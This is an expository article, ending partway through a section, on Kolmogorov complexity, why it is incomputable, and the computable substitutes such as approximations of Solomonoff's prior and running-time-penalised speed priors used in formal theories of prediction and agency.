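# Kolmogorov complexity in formal theories of agency, and the computable measures that replace it

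## What Kolmogorov complexity is and why no program can compute it

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A text, a picture or a table of measurements counts as simple if a short program produces it, and complex otherwise. The measure applies to a single object and needs no assumption about where the object came from. Three people arrived at it independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Ray Solomonoff (1964) wanted a theory of induction, Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) a measure of information, and Gregory Chaitin (1966) an account of randomness.

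Formal theories of prediction, agency and preference later came to use Kolmogorov complexity as their measure of simplicity. It can determine how plausible a hypothesis is before any evidence, how much weight an environment gets in a test of intelligence, or which account of a person's wishes to choose. Nobody can run these theories as written, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

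### Three strings of a million bits

Any file is a string of bits, so strings will do as the objects. Take three, each a million bits long.

The first string is all zeros. The 16-character Python program `print("0"*10**6)` prints it, so its complexity in that language is at most 128 bits. The second string holds the first million binary digits of π. A program of a few hundred characters can compute π to any precision, so the string's complexity is at most a few thousand bits, even though it looks like noise. The third string records a million tosses of a fair coin. A program can always print it by quoting it in full, which takes a million bits plus a few more for the instruction, and there is almost certainly no program much shorter than that.

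That "almost certainly" follows from counting programs. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each prints at most one string, so at least a fraction 1−2^(−c) of all strings of length n have complexity n−c or more. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the bound in this form. For a million tosses and c = 20, fewer than one sequence in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits.

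The definition itself is one line. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can simulate every other computer when it receives a suitable program. Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

U is the reference machine, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language. The definition puts no limit on running time, so a program that runs for longer than the age of the universe counts the same as one of the same length that finishes at once. Theories that penalize running time change the definition. As Shen (2015) stresses in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, only the decompressor U appears in the definition, which gives no method for finding a short program.

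### Programs that mark their own end

Most theories of agency, including Hutter's theory of the agent AIXI, use a version of K in which no valid program may be the beginning of another. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free, and a machine that reads one bit at a time can detect where a program ends from the bits alone. Bédard gives the example of a code that uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The stream 0111010110 can only be decoded as A, D, A, B, C, and each letter can be decoded as soon as its last bit arrives.

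Requiring a program to mark its own end adds little to its length. A program that quotes the coin-toss string must also encode the string's length, which takes 39 bits for a million-bit string in one of Bédard's codes.

In return, program lengths behave like probabilities. Think of each program p as the set of all numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with the bits of p. That set is an interval of length 2^(−|p|), which is also the chance that |p| coin tosses spell out p. If no program is the beginning of another, the intervals never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Applied to the shortest program for each string, it gives

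Σ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ 1, with the sum over all strings x.

Without the requirement, the sum grows without limit. About 2^n strings have complexity n or less, so each extra bit of length adds roughly the same amount, and the weights cannot serve as probabilities. Complexity defined without the requirement is called plain complexity, C(x). Shen mostly uses it, as does Vitányi (2020) in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. C and K differ by at most about twice the logarithm of C, so the arguments below work for either.

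### How much the reference machine matters

Nothing singles out Python. Suppose someone prefers the language LISP and finds a short LISP program for x. A Python user can take a LISP interpreter written in Python, attach the LISP program to it, and have a Python program for x. It is longer than the LISP program by the length of the interpreter, and that length does not depend on x. Shen compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, where the sender packs the decompression program together with the file. In general, for reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

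|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This result, the invariance theorem, holds for machines that can take an interpreter as the first part of a program, which universality alone does not guarantee. Vitányi's counterexample is a machine that accepts a program only if it is written twice in a row. The machine can still compute everything, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference. The theory excludes such machines by requiring the reference machine to be "optimal", meaning that no other machine gives complexities that are lower by more than a constant.

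For long strings and ordinary languages the constant hardly matters. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's view that for "reasonable" choices the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was for practical purposes unique. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c, and it is easy to build a machine that makes c very large. Let s be the coin-toss string from above, and let V be a machine that prints s and stops if the first bit of its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs U on the rest of the input. V is universal and optimal, but on V the complexity of s is one bit, and that of the million zeros is one bit higher than on U, so s is now the simpler string. An interpreter for V written for U has to contain s, so c is about a million, and a longer s would make it larger.

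*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that for any two strings, one can construct a universal machine that reverses their order of complexity. V is plainly a cheat, but it is harder to say in general what makes it one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists the choice of reference machine among the field's open problems and suggests arguing about natural encodings, since intuitions about those are firmer than intuitions about natural machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural machines from the probability that one universal machine simulates another, and calls it remarkable but unsuccessful. The objection matters most for short strings. If c is a few thousand bits, a claim that one 100-bit string is simpler than another depends almost entirely on the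 language.

### The proof that no program computes K

The proof turns the Berry paradox, an old puzzle about language, into a theorem. In Bédard's version, only finitely many numbers have an English description of twenty syllables or fewer, so there is a smallest number that has none. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables. In English, one can blame the paradox on the vagueness of "described". The proof removes that vagueness by replacing "described in English" with "printed by a program".

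Suppose, then, that a program of 1,000,000 bits computed K(x) for every string x.

1. Write a second program around it. It goes through all strings in order, the short ones first, and calls the first program on each to obtain its complexity. When it meets a string with complexity above 2,000,000, it prints that string and halts.
2. The search must succeed. Only finitely many programs have 2,000,000 bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many strings, so some string has no program that short.
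3. Add up the length of the second program. The built-in routine takes 1,000,000 bits. The search loop is a few lines of code, say 10,000 bits. The number 2,000,000 takes about 40 bits, even in a form that marks its own end. The total is below 1,011,000.
4. The string it prints therefore has a program of fewer than 1,011,000 bits. By the way the search picked it, it has none of 2,000,000 bits or fewer. Both cannot be true, so the program that computes K does not exist.

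The argument does not depend on these particular figures. However the supposed program computes K, and however long it is, one can choose a threshold t larger than the combined length of the program, the loop and the description of t, because writing t down takes only about 2 log t bits.

Shen uses the same argument to show that any program that always returns a number at or below the true complexity must stay under some fixed ceiling for all strings. Vitányi uses a version of it to show that no program can return the exact complexity of every string in an infinite set, even if it may decline to answer on the others. A program can do this for a finite set, because it can contain the values in a table. According to Vitányi, Solomonoff hinted at the result in 1964 and Kolmogorov asserted it without proof in 1965. Zvonkin and Levin perhaps gave the first written proof in 1970.

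### The link to the halting problem

The obvious way to compute K(x) is to try all programs in order of length and stop at the first that prints x. But some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. With a device that could decide this, we could discard the programs that never halt, run the rest in order of length, and take the length of the first one that prints x.

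A device that computed K(x) for any string x would also let us solve the halting problem, so the two problems are equally hard. With such a device, we could find a shortest program for each n-bit string x by running all programs of K(x) bits in parallel until one prints x. Let R(n) be the longest running time among these shortest programs.

Suppose a program p of m bits halts, but only after more than R(n) steps, where n = 2m. Then a third program could run p, count its steps, run every program shorter than n bits for the same number of steps, and print the first n-bit string that none of them had produced. Such a string exists because there are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits. Its complexity is at least 2m, because the programs ran long enough to print every n-bit string of lower complexity. But the third program consists of p and c bits of fixed code,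 and its total length, m + c, is less than 2m when m exceeds c. This is a contradiction, so any m-bit program with m > c that is still running after R(2m) steps will run forever. A finite table can record which programs of c bits or fewer halt.

Vitányi reports that some strings contain almost none of the information needed to work out their own complexity. The complexity of a string of length n is a number that takes at most about log n bits to write down. For every n, there are strings of that length whose complexity still takes log n bits, up to a constant, to specify to someone who already has the string. The missing information is about which programs halt.

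Chaitin encoded that information in one number, Ω, the probability that the reference machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. Ω is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt, and the Kraft inequality keeps it at or below 1. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) restates the result that the first n binary digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find them, one runs all programs in parallel and adds the weight 2^(−|p|) of each program that halts, until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt, because its weight would carry the total past Ω.

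### Approximation without a known error

Upper bounds on K can still be computed. K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x, and an ordinary file compressor yields bounds of this kind. Vitányi describes a procedure that, for a time limit t, runs every program up to about the length of x for t steps each. It records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, or the length of x plus a constant if none has. As t grows, the recorded value never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x) and stays there.

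There is no general way to tell when that point has come, because a program that could tell would compute K. If the procedure ran on the digits of π, with no hint of where they came from, its estimate would stay near a million until the search reached and finished one of the short programs, then drop to a few thousand. The earlier estimates would give no sign of the coming drop, and the estimate may drop again after a long stretch at a few thousand. Vitányi also shows that for every time limit t and every margin of error, there are infinitely many strings whose complexity the procedure overestimates by more than that margin.

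Vitányi describes a surprising result by Bauwens, Makhlin, Vereshchagin and Zimand. Given only x, an algorithm can compute a list that is certain to contain a program for x whose length is within a constant of the shortest. The list grows as the square of the length of x, and no list that grows more slowly is enough. For the coin-toss string, it would have roughly a trillion candidates. Picking out the right one runs into the halting problem again, because some candidates may never finish.

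Computability theory has names for these degrees of access, each defined by what a program can do towards finding the value f(x). Leike and Hutter (2015) apply them to theories of learning in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

| Property of f | What a program can do | What remains if someone stops it early |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Output f(x) to any precision asked for | Nothing is lost by waiting, since the run ends |
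| Upper semicomputable | Output guesses that never rise and converge to f(x) | A ceiling on f(x) |
| Lower semicomputable | Output guesses that never fall and converge to f(x) | A floor under f(x) |
| Limit computable | Output guesses that converge to f(x), perhaps wandering up and down | A guess with no known error |

K is upper semicomputable. Ω is lower semicomputable because the weight of the halted programs only grows, and so is Solomonoff's prior, for the same reason. Every semicomputable function is also limit computable, but some limit computable functions are not semicomputable. For example, the ratio of two quantities that a program approaches from below can be limit computable without being semicomputable. The estimate of the ratio rises as the numerator grows and falls as the denominator grows, so it never gives a bound on either side.

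Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable function as one with an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any point to take its current answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough. They hold that any ideal model of learning should be at least limit computable, since an ideal that no ordinary machine can approach is useless in practice. This requirement is reasonable but weak, because an algorithm can meet it and still give bad answers for longer than any user could wait.

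### What a formal theory cannot prove

Mathematical proof, like blind search, is limited as a way to show that no short program prints the coin-toss string. Chaitin showed that for any formal theory whose theorems are true, there is a constant L such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) > t" with t above L.

The proof repeats Berry's argument with a search through proofs instead of strings. A formal theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, amounts to a program that lists theorems. A second program can go through this list until it finds a theorem "K(x) > t" for some string x, and then print x. This program consists of the theory's program, some search code, and about 2 log t bits to encode the number t, so for large t it is shorter than t bits. If the search succeeded for such a t, x would have a program shorter than t bits and the theorem would be false, so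 the search never succeeds.

Shen puts the constant at no more than roughly 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. The chance that a million coin tosses, like those in the third string, have a complexity of 100,000 or less is smaller than one in 2^899,999, so nobody will ever see it happen. Set theory can prove, by the counting argument, that nearly all million-bit strings are more complex than that, but it cannot prove this of any particular string.

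*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can calculate a suitable value for this constant from the axioms, and that for any theory containing a weak form of arithmetic, it is enough to assume consistency. But no algorithm can use that constant to produce a string with complexity above it. New axioms help only in a trivial way. One can add a true axiom stating that a particular string has a complexity above one billion, but the axiom has to contain the string, which makes the theory a billion bits longer. This is consistent with the theorem in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, by which a theory cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds the theory's own complexity plus a constant.

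The theorem makes K hard to use as a measure of simplicity. To show that one hypothesis is simpler than another, one would naturally give a short program for the first and prove that the second has no short program. Above the constant, the second step is impossible. An apparent difference in complexity may then only mean that nobody has yet found a short program for the second hypothesis.

### A prior with no hand-picked list

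Theorists of agency still wanted such a measure, because an agent that learns must begin with some beliefs. Bayesian probability theory gives a rule for revising beliefs given evidence, but leaves open which hypotheses to consider and how much to trust each at the start. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews the usual ways of setting this initial trust, such as equal weights or appeals to symmetry. They work for small lists of hypotheses that a statistician has drawn up beforehand, but typically fail for very large or infinite classes. Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to do without such a list, by giving every hypothesis ν that a program can express the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Simple hypotheses start with more weight, but no computable hypothesis starts at zero, so evidence can in principle confirm any of them. The Kraft inequality keeps the total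 weight at or below 1. Hutter shows that if the true hypothesis is μ, the expected total error of the resulting predictions is at most K(μ) ln 2. The error is measured as a squared distance between predicted and true probabilities and summed over an unlimited future. No other prior that a short program can approximate from below improves on that guarantee by more than a constant.

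## Solomonoff's prior and its computable approximations

Giving every hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)) produces a predictor that averages over every hypothesis a program can express. Solomonoff sketched an equivalent construction without hypotheses in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. In this construction, Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output of the reference machine U begins with the string x when coin tosses determine each bit of its program.

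The machine must be monotone, which means that it writes its output one bit at a time, can never erase a bit, and may go on forever. A program p counts towards x if U, after reading p, prints x (perhaps followed by more), and if no shorter beginning of p would have been enough. Coin tosses spell out p with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), with the sum over all programs p that count towards x.

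Predictions come from division. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x).

Short programs contribute most to M. The Python program `while 1:print(end="01")` prints 0101... forever. Including a newline to mark its end, the program has 24 characters, or 192 bits. If Python is the reference machine, M therefore gives every string of the form 0101... a probability of at least 2^(−192), whatever its length. A fair coin would produce the billion-bit string of this form with probability 2^(−1,000,000,000).

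### What the prior guarantees

This floor limits the number of bad predictions. M's probability for a string is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive bit, so the product falls by at least half each time the correct bit has a probability of ½ or less. On 0101... the product never drops below 2^(−192), so this can happen at most 192 times in the whole sequence. The same argument works for any sequence that a program can print. If a program for the binary digits of π takes 3,000 bits, M assigns the correct digit a probability of ½ or less at most 3,000 times.

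Sources that involve chance need one more step. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a sequence in which 0 turns up 70% of the time and nothing else is regular. For any computable source μ there is a floor of the same kind: up to a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x. The literature calls this property dominance. It follows that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds about K(μ) bits. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit of x. Measured in natural logarithms, each term is on average at least twice the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1. This gives the bound on total error in Solomonoff's form, where the expected sum of the squared differences is at most about

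½ K(μ) ln 2.

If describing the 70% source takes 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of errors of at least 0.1 is below 3,500. Leike and Hutter state a similar guarantee for wrong guesses. If someone who knows μ would make E wrong guesses on average, someone who uses M would make at most E plus a number on the order of √E.

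The bound does not specify when prediction errors will occur. It depends on K(μ), which no program can compute, and the user does not know the source μ. Even after a million good predictions, the user therefore cannot tell how many bad ones remain.

### Probability that leaks away

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. For example, a toy machine might have three programs: program 0 prints 0101... forever, program 10 prints a single 0 and then no more bits, and program 11 prints 1s forever. Their weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. The string 0 has probability ¾ because the outputs of programs 0 and 10 both begin with it, while 01 has probability ½ and 00 has probability zero. After a 0, the predicted probability is therefore 2/3 for a 1 and zero for a 0. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that program 10 is running, in which case there is no next bit.

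Solomonoff's prior M is only a semimeasure. A universal machine has infinitely many programs that print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). In 1964 Solomonoff also proposed averaging over the computable probability measures alone, which loses no probability. But no program can list exactly those measures, because it would have to decide which programs always produce an answer. Levin had reason to accept semimeasures instead, because a program can list the ones that are semicomputable from below, and M belongs to that class.

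The missing probability has no obvious meaning, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats it as a formal necessity. He rejects the suggestion that it represents something like the chance that the universe ends, because if every prediction problem fits into a binary sequence, that event could be encoded in the sequence too.

One can remove the leak, but the repaired prior is harder to compute. Leike and Hutter classify the variants as follows.

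| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M itself | Semicomputable from below | Limit computable |
| M rescaled at every step so that the two predictions add up to 1 | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Not even limit computable on some reference machines | Not even limit computable on some reference machines |

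The top row means that a program can approximate M(x) from below but cannot do the same for a prediction, which is a ratio of two such values. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could approximate M(1|x) from below. We could then feed the predictor 1s until the program confirms that the next 1 has a probability above ½, which must happen eventually because 111... is a computable sequence and M's predictions converge on it. We then insert a 0, return to 1s until the program again confirms a value above ½, insert another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives every inserted 0 a probability below ½. That makes infinitely many bad predictions, but the error bound allows only finitely many. The proof would not work with an estimate that can also decrease, because a value above ½ might later fall back.

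### Two replies to the critics

Critics object that M, as a theory of prediction, depends on the reference machine and is incomputable. Each objection has a standard reply.

Defenders reply to the first objection that priors from different machines agree in the long run. Let W be a machine that prints 0101... forever if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs U on the remaining input. W gives 0101... a probability of more than ½ before any data arrive, whereas U may give it as little as 2^(−192). If the data depart from 0101..., they rule out the built-in program, and the two machines make the same predictions from then on. If the data follow 0101..., both predictions for the correct bit approach 1. More generally, the error bound holds for every reference machine, so on data from any computable source all versions of M approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other, with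 probability 1.

Predictions based on different reference machines may agree only after a lot of data. Solomonoff concedes that on small samples, which he calls common in AI, the choice of machine can change the results considerably. He long thought this a serious flaw, but later came to see it as an advantage because a statistician can build prior knowledge into the reference machine. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of M there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. No computable source produces such sequences with positive probability.

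Defenders reply to the second objection that one can approximate M from below by adding up the weights of the programs that print x within limits on length and running time. In Solomonoff's version, a model R that gives the data so far the probability S has the weight 2^(−|R|) S, and he proposes to spend the available time finding a set of models with the largest total weight. Every such total is below the exact value, so the approximation with the larger total is closer to the ideal on the data so far.

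### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which he took to be seeking a universal formal method for learning from experience. Putnam required that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. He proved that no method has both properties.

Let P be any computable predictor. Build a sequence D as follows.

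1. Run P with no data. If P gives 1 a probability above ½, let the first bit of D be 0. If P gives 0 a probability above ½, let it be 1. In a tie, choose 0.
2. Run P on the bits of D so far, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

D is computable because the steps above are a program for it, with P as a subroutine. These steps ensure that P never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½, whereas a predictor that had detected the pattern would give the correct bits probabilities approaching 1. P therefore fails on D. Since P could be any computable predictor, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

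The proof assumes that a program can compare P's output with ½. If P only approximates its probabilities, to any requested precision, the comparison might never finish when a probability is exactly ½. The proof still works if the program instead chooses a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6, which it can always find.

Laplace's rule makes a good test case because its diagonal sequence is so simple. The rule gives a 1 the probability

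(ones seen + 1) / (bits seen + 2).

Hutter recalls the most famous use of Laplace's rule. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, and put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. For this rule, each bit of D is the one the rule considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. With no data, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so D begins with 0. After 0, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After 01 it is 2/4, so the next bit is 0, and after 010 it is 2/5, so the next bit is 1. D continues to alternate as 0101... . The probabilities the rule gives to the correct bits begin 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and never exceed 1/2, even though the pattern is easy to see after ten bits.

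Laplace's rule gives the first million bits of 0101... a probability of about 2^(−1,000,010), no better than coin tossing, while Solomonoff's prior M, with Python as the reference machine, gives them at least 2^(−192). Laplace's rule does badly here because it uses only the number of 1s and ignores their order. A predictor that detected the alternation would do better on this sequence, but Putnam's construction would produce a different sequence that it predicts badly.

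M escapes the diagonal argument because it is not computable. The theorem proves that M cannot be computable, since M's error bound guarantees success on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows that the problem also arises for limit-computable predictors, none of which does as well as all the others. The same diagonal argument goes through with the help of a device that solves the halting problem, and a similar argument works at every higher level.

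Raising the time limit as the data come in does not help either. The approximations converge to M for any fixed string, but a forecaster has to stop the calculation and issue a prediction before each new bit. Sterkenburg asks how the forecaster decides when to stop. If a computable rule decides, the whole procedure, including the growing time limit, is one computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no computable rule does, the procedure is not computable and so cannot serve as a computable replacement for M.

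### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of reference machine, and it cannot be computed. The standard replies are that priors based on different machines converge, and that people can use computable approximations. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these replies undermine each other, because the convergence holds for the exact priors, while people can only use the approximations, which do not always converge.

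Laplace's rule shows how this happens. Machine W added 0101... to U as a built-in program, and in the long run the addition made no difference. Let Q be the predictor that makes the same addition to Laplace's rule, starting with half its weight on the hypothesis that the data are 0101... forever and half on Laplace's rule. Q is computable. If the data depart from 0101..., Q's predictions become those of Laplace's rule. But if the data follow 0101..., Q's probability for the correct bit approaches 1, while that of Laplace's rule stays at ½ or below. The addition matters here because Laplace's rule gives the infinite sequence 0101... probability zero, which no amount of data can raise, whereas U already gave it a positive probability.

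The same can be done with any computable predictor P that gives every finite string positive probability. Putnam's construction supplies a computable sequence D, and P assigns the first n bits of D a probability of at most 2^(−n). A second predictor that puts half its weight on D and half on P is also computable, and the two never come to agree on D. This can happen even between two approximations of M that use the same reference machine. An approximation with a sufficiently generous time limit will include the program for D, which P's stricter limit excluded, so a better approximation may disagree forever with a worse one.

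Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, generalize a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) about when shared evidence brings two people to agree. They measure disagreement by the largest difference in the probabilities the two people assign to any event, including events about the infinite future. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if every event with probability zero for the second person also has probability zero for the first, then the first must be certain that shared evidence will bring the disagreement down to 0. Nielsen and Stewart require this condition only for events about finite stretches of evidence. They prove that the first person must then be certain that the disagreement will go either to 0 or to 1, the largest possible value.

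Q and Laplace's rule follow this law. Their distance starts at ½ because Q gives the event "0101... forever" a probability of ½ and Laplace's rule gives it zero. The distance drops to 0 as soon as the data depart from the pattern. While the data follow the pattern, the distance rises towards 1, reaching 6/7 after two bits and exceeding 0.999 after ten. A person who holds Q therefore gives polarisation a probability of ½, while a person who follows Laplace's rule is certain of consensus because she gives the only sequence that would polarise them a probability of zero.

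Polarisation in this sense can be harmless in practice. Suppose the built-in hypothesis is "1s forever" instead, and the data are all 1s. Laplace's rule gives the infinite sequence of 1s probability zero, so the two predictors polarise, but both give the next 1 a probability that approaches 1, and they differ only over the unlimited future. Hutter criticises the rule on this point, because it can never confirm that all ravens are black, however many black ravens are observed. Polarisation is more serious on Putnam's sequence, because the two predictors differ about the next bit.

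According to Neth, defenders of Solomonoff's theory must therefore choose between guaranteed convergence and computability. If they insist on convergence, their theory is essentially uncomputable, and they cannot obtain its predictions. If they settle for computable approximations, they lose the guarantee that the effects of different starting points eventually disappear. The choice of reference machine and time limit may then affect predictions permanently, which revives the old objection that the theory is subjective.

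Neth anticipates the reply that an approximation is only a calculating aid and that its outputs are not the user's real probabilities. But the user acts on those outputs and cannot find out what probabilities M would have assigned. Two people who use different approximations may then disagree forever about the same data, even though the uncomputable priors they are approximating would have led them to agree.

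A better defence is that D is unlikely to arise for any serious predictor. Computing D requires running the predictor at every bit, so a predictor with a huge time limit fails only on a sequence that takes a comparably huge amount of computation to generate. This defence is reasonable for data from nature, but less so for an opponent who has a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it. It also gives up universality, because the user now assumes that the data come from a source that needs little computation. The speed priors make an assumption of this kind.

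### M as a gold standard

Solomonoff knew the diagonal argument and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He called a method complete if it finds every regularity that a program can describe, and the argument shows that no computable method is complete. In 1997 he wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for M, could "serve as a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems" in spite of its incomputability. The 2009 chapter calls incomputability desirable, because a computable method always misses the same regularities, while someone who approximates M and keeps searching will eventually get as little prediction error as possible.

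Solomonoff admits that the searcher never has a useful limit on the remaining distance to M, but says that practical prediction rarely requires one. It does require an estimate of how well the current model will do on new data, which ordinary methods can supply. Cross-validation, for example, fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Prediction also requires a way to compare models, and for this he uses |R| − log₂ S, the number of bits needed to state the model and then encode the data using it.

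This is sound advice, but cross-validation works equally well for a predictor unrelated to M. An unlimited search on fixed data is assured of eventual success, but that assurance no longer holds once the searcher has to predict bit by bit under a computable stopping rule.

Sterkenburg's main objection is that "approximate M" excludes no computable predictor. For any such predictor, one can construct a universal machine on which a time-limited version of M is exactly that predictor, by making the machine simulate nothing else within the limit. Laplace's rule and every learning method now in use then count as approximations of Solomonoff's prior. A defender can reply that such a machine is rigged and that only approximations on a natural machine should count, but this needs a separate argument, because the error bound holds for both kinds of machine. To Sterkenburg, such arguments look like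 arguments for a particular inductive bias, the restrictive assumption about the data that every real learning method has to make. He also takes up Neth's dilemma. Any approximation loses the universal reliability that set M apart, so two approximations need not converge even on data from a computable source.

He also doubts that M supports Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple hypotheses. The apparent support comes from the definition with coin tosses, which gives short programs more weight. But feeding universal machines tosses of a heavily biased coin yields exactly the same family of priors, and a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. The proof of the error bound uses only dominance, which all members of the family share. The bound therefore explains why M predicts well without showing that a preference for simplicity is the reason.

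A computable mixture keeps a narrower guarantee of the same form. It averages the predictions of a list of predictors that a program can run, giving predictor i an initial weight w(i) and shifting weight after each bit towards those that did well. Sterkenburg shows that on every sequence, whatever produced it, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. With 1,024 predictors of equal initial weight, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best predictor. The guarantee covers only the predictors on the list, and by Putnam's theorem no computable list includes every computable predictor. Choosing the list therefore means choosing an inductive bias, and Sterkenburg recommends that designers of learning methods ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

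## Priors that charge a program for its running time

A designer might bias a prior toward data that did not take long to compute. Solomonoff's prior M has no such bias, because it ignores running time. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which conflicts with the intuitive notion of simplicity. Measures that take running time into account avoid this and are also computable.

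### Time limits and time penalties

The simplest measure of this kind, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t(n) might be n². Vitányi's time-limited search only approximates K, but it computes K^t exactly because programs that exceed the limit do not count.

A fixed limit treats all programs within it alike and excludes a program that needs one step more. Levin complexity, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length instead. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then

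Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }, with the minimum over all programs p that print x.

In Kt complexity, doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as lengthening the program by one bit. If a 3,000-bit program prints the first million binary digits of π in 2^40 steps, the Kt of that string is at most 3,040.

Kt is computable because the program that quotes x in full gives an upper bound on Kt(x). Suppose the bound for a million-bit string is 1,000,100. A program that is longer than 1,000,100 bits or runs for more than 2^1,000,100 steps cannot give a lower value, so a finite search finds Kt(x). The Berry argument, which shows that no program computes K, fails for Kt. A short program can still search for a string with Kt above some threshold, but the search takes so long that the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time also exceeds the threshold.

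### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber first defined a prior based on running time in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The prior uses a search procedure called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, a 1-bit program gets 512 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, each of these programs gets twice as many steps, and each 11-bit program gets one. A program p prints x in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i, so x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up.

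Schmidhuber's postulate was that the total probability of all strings that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gave phase i the probability 2^(−i) and let coin tosses choose a program within the phase:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−|p|), where the outer sum is over phases i and the inner sum is over the programs p that print x in phase i.

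The length of a program enters this formula twice. Program p first prints x in phase |p| + log₂ t(p, x), or just after, which contributes a factor of about 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x). The coin tosses contribute another 2^(−|p|). All later phases together only double the total. Up to a constant factor, then, S_Fast gives a program the weight 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts the length once:

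S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), with the sum over all programs p that print x.

Suppose two programs, A and B, print the same data. A is shorter and B is faster.

| | Program A | Program B | Which has more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 120 bits | |
| Running time | 2^40 steps | 2^10 steps | |
| Weight in M | 2^(−100) | 2^(−120) | A, by a factor of 2^20 |
| Weight in S_Kt | 2^(−140) | 2^(−130) | B, by a factor of 2^10 |
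| Weight in S_Fast | 2^(−240) | 2^(−250) | A, by a factor of 2^10 |

S_Fast gives more weight to A, the shorter and slower program, even though FAST finds B ten phases earlier. Despite its name, S_Fast penalizes running time less, relative to program length, than S_Kt does. Shortening a program by one bit offsets a fourfold increase in running time under S_Fast, but only a doubling under S_Kt.

Running times grow with the data, so the balance between A and B can shift. If A takes n² steps to print n bits and B takes only n, B overtakes A after about a million bits in S_Kt and about a trillion in S_Fast, but never in M. More generally, if some program prints the data in f(n) steps, the share of the weight held by programs that take much longer than f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Schmidhuber proved this for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues later proved it for S_Kt.

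### What the speed priors guarantee

The main theorem about S_Kt covers any source μ that a program can estimate in polynomial time. This means that the program calculates the probability of an n-bit string, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps that some polynomial in n bounds. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss over n predictions for someone who knows μ. Someone who predicts with S_Kt then has an expected loss of at most

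L + 2D + 2√(L·D), where D is of order log n.

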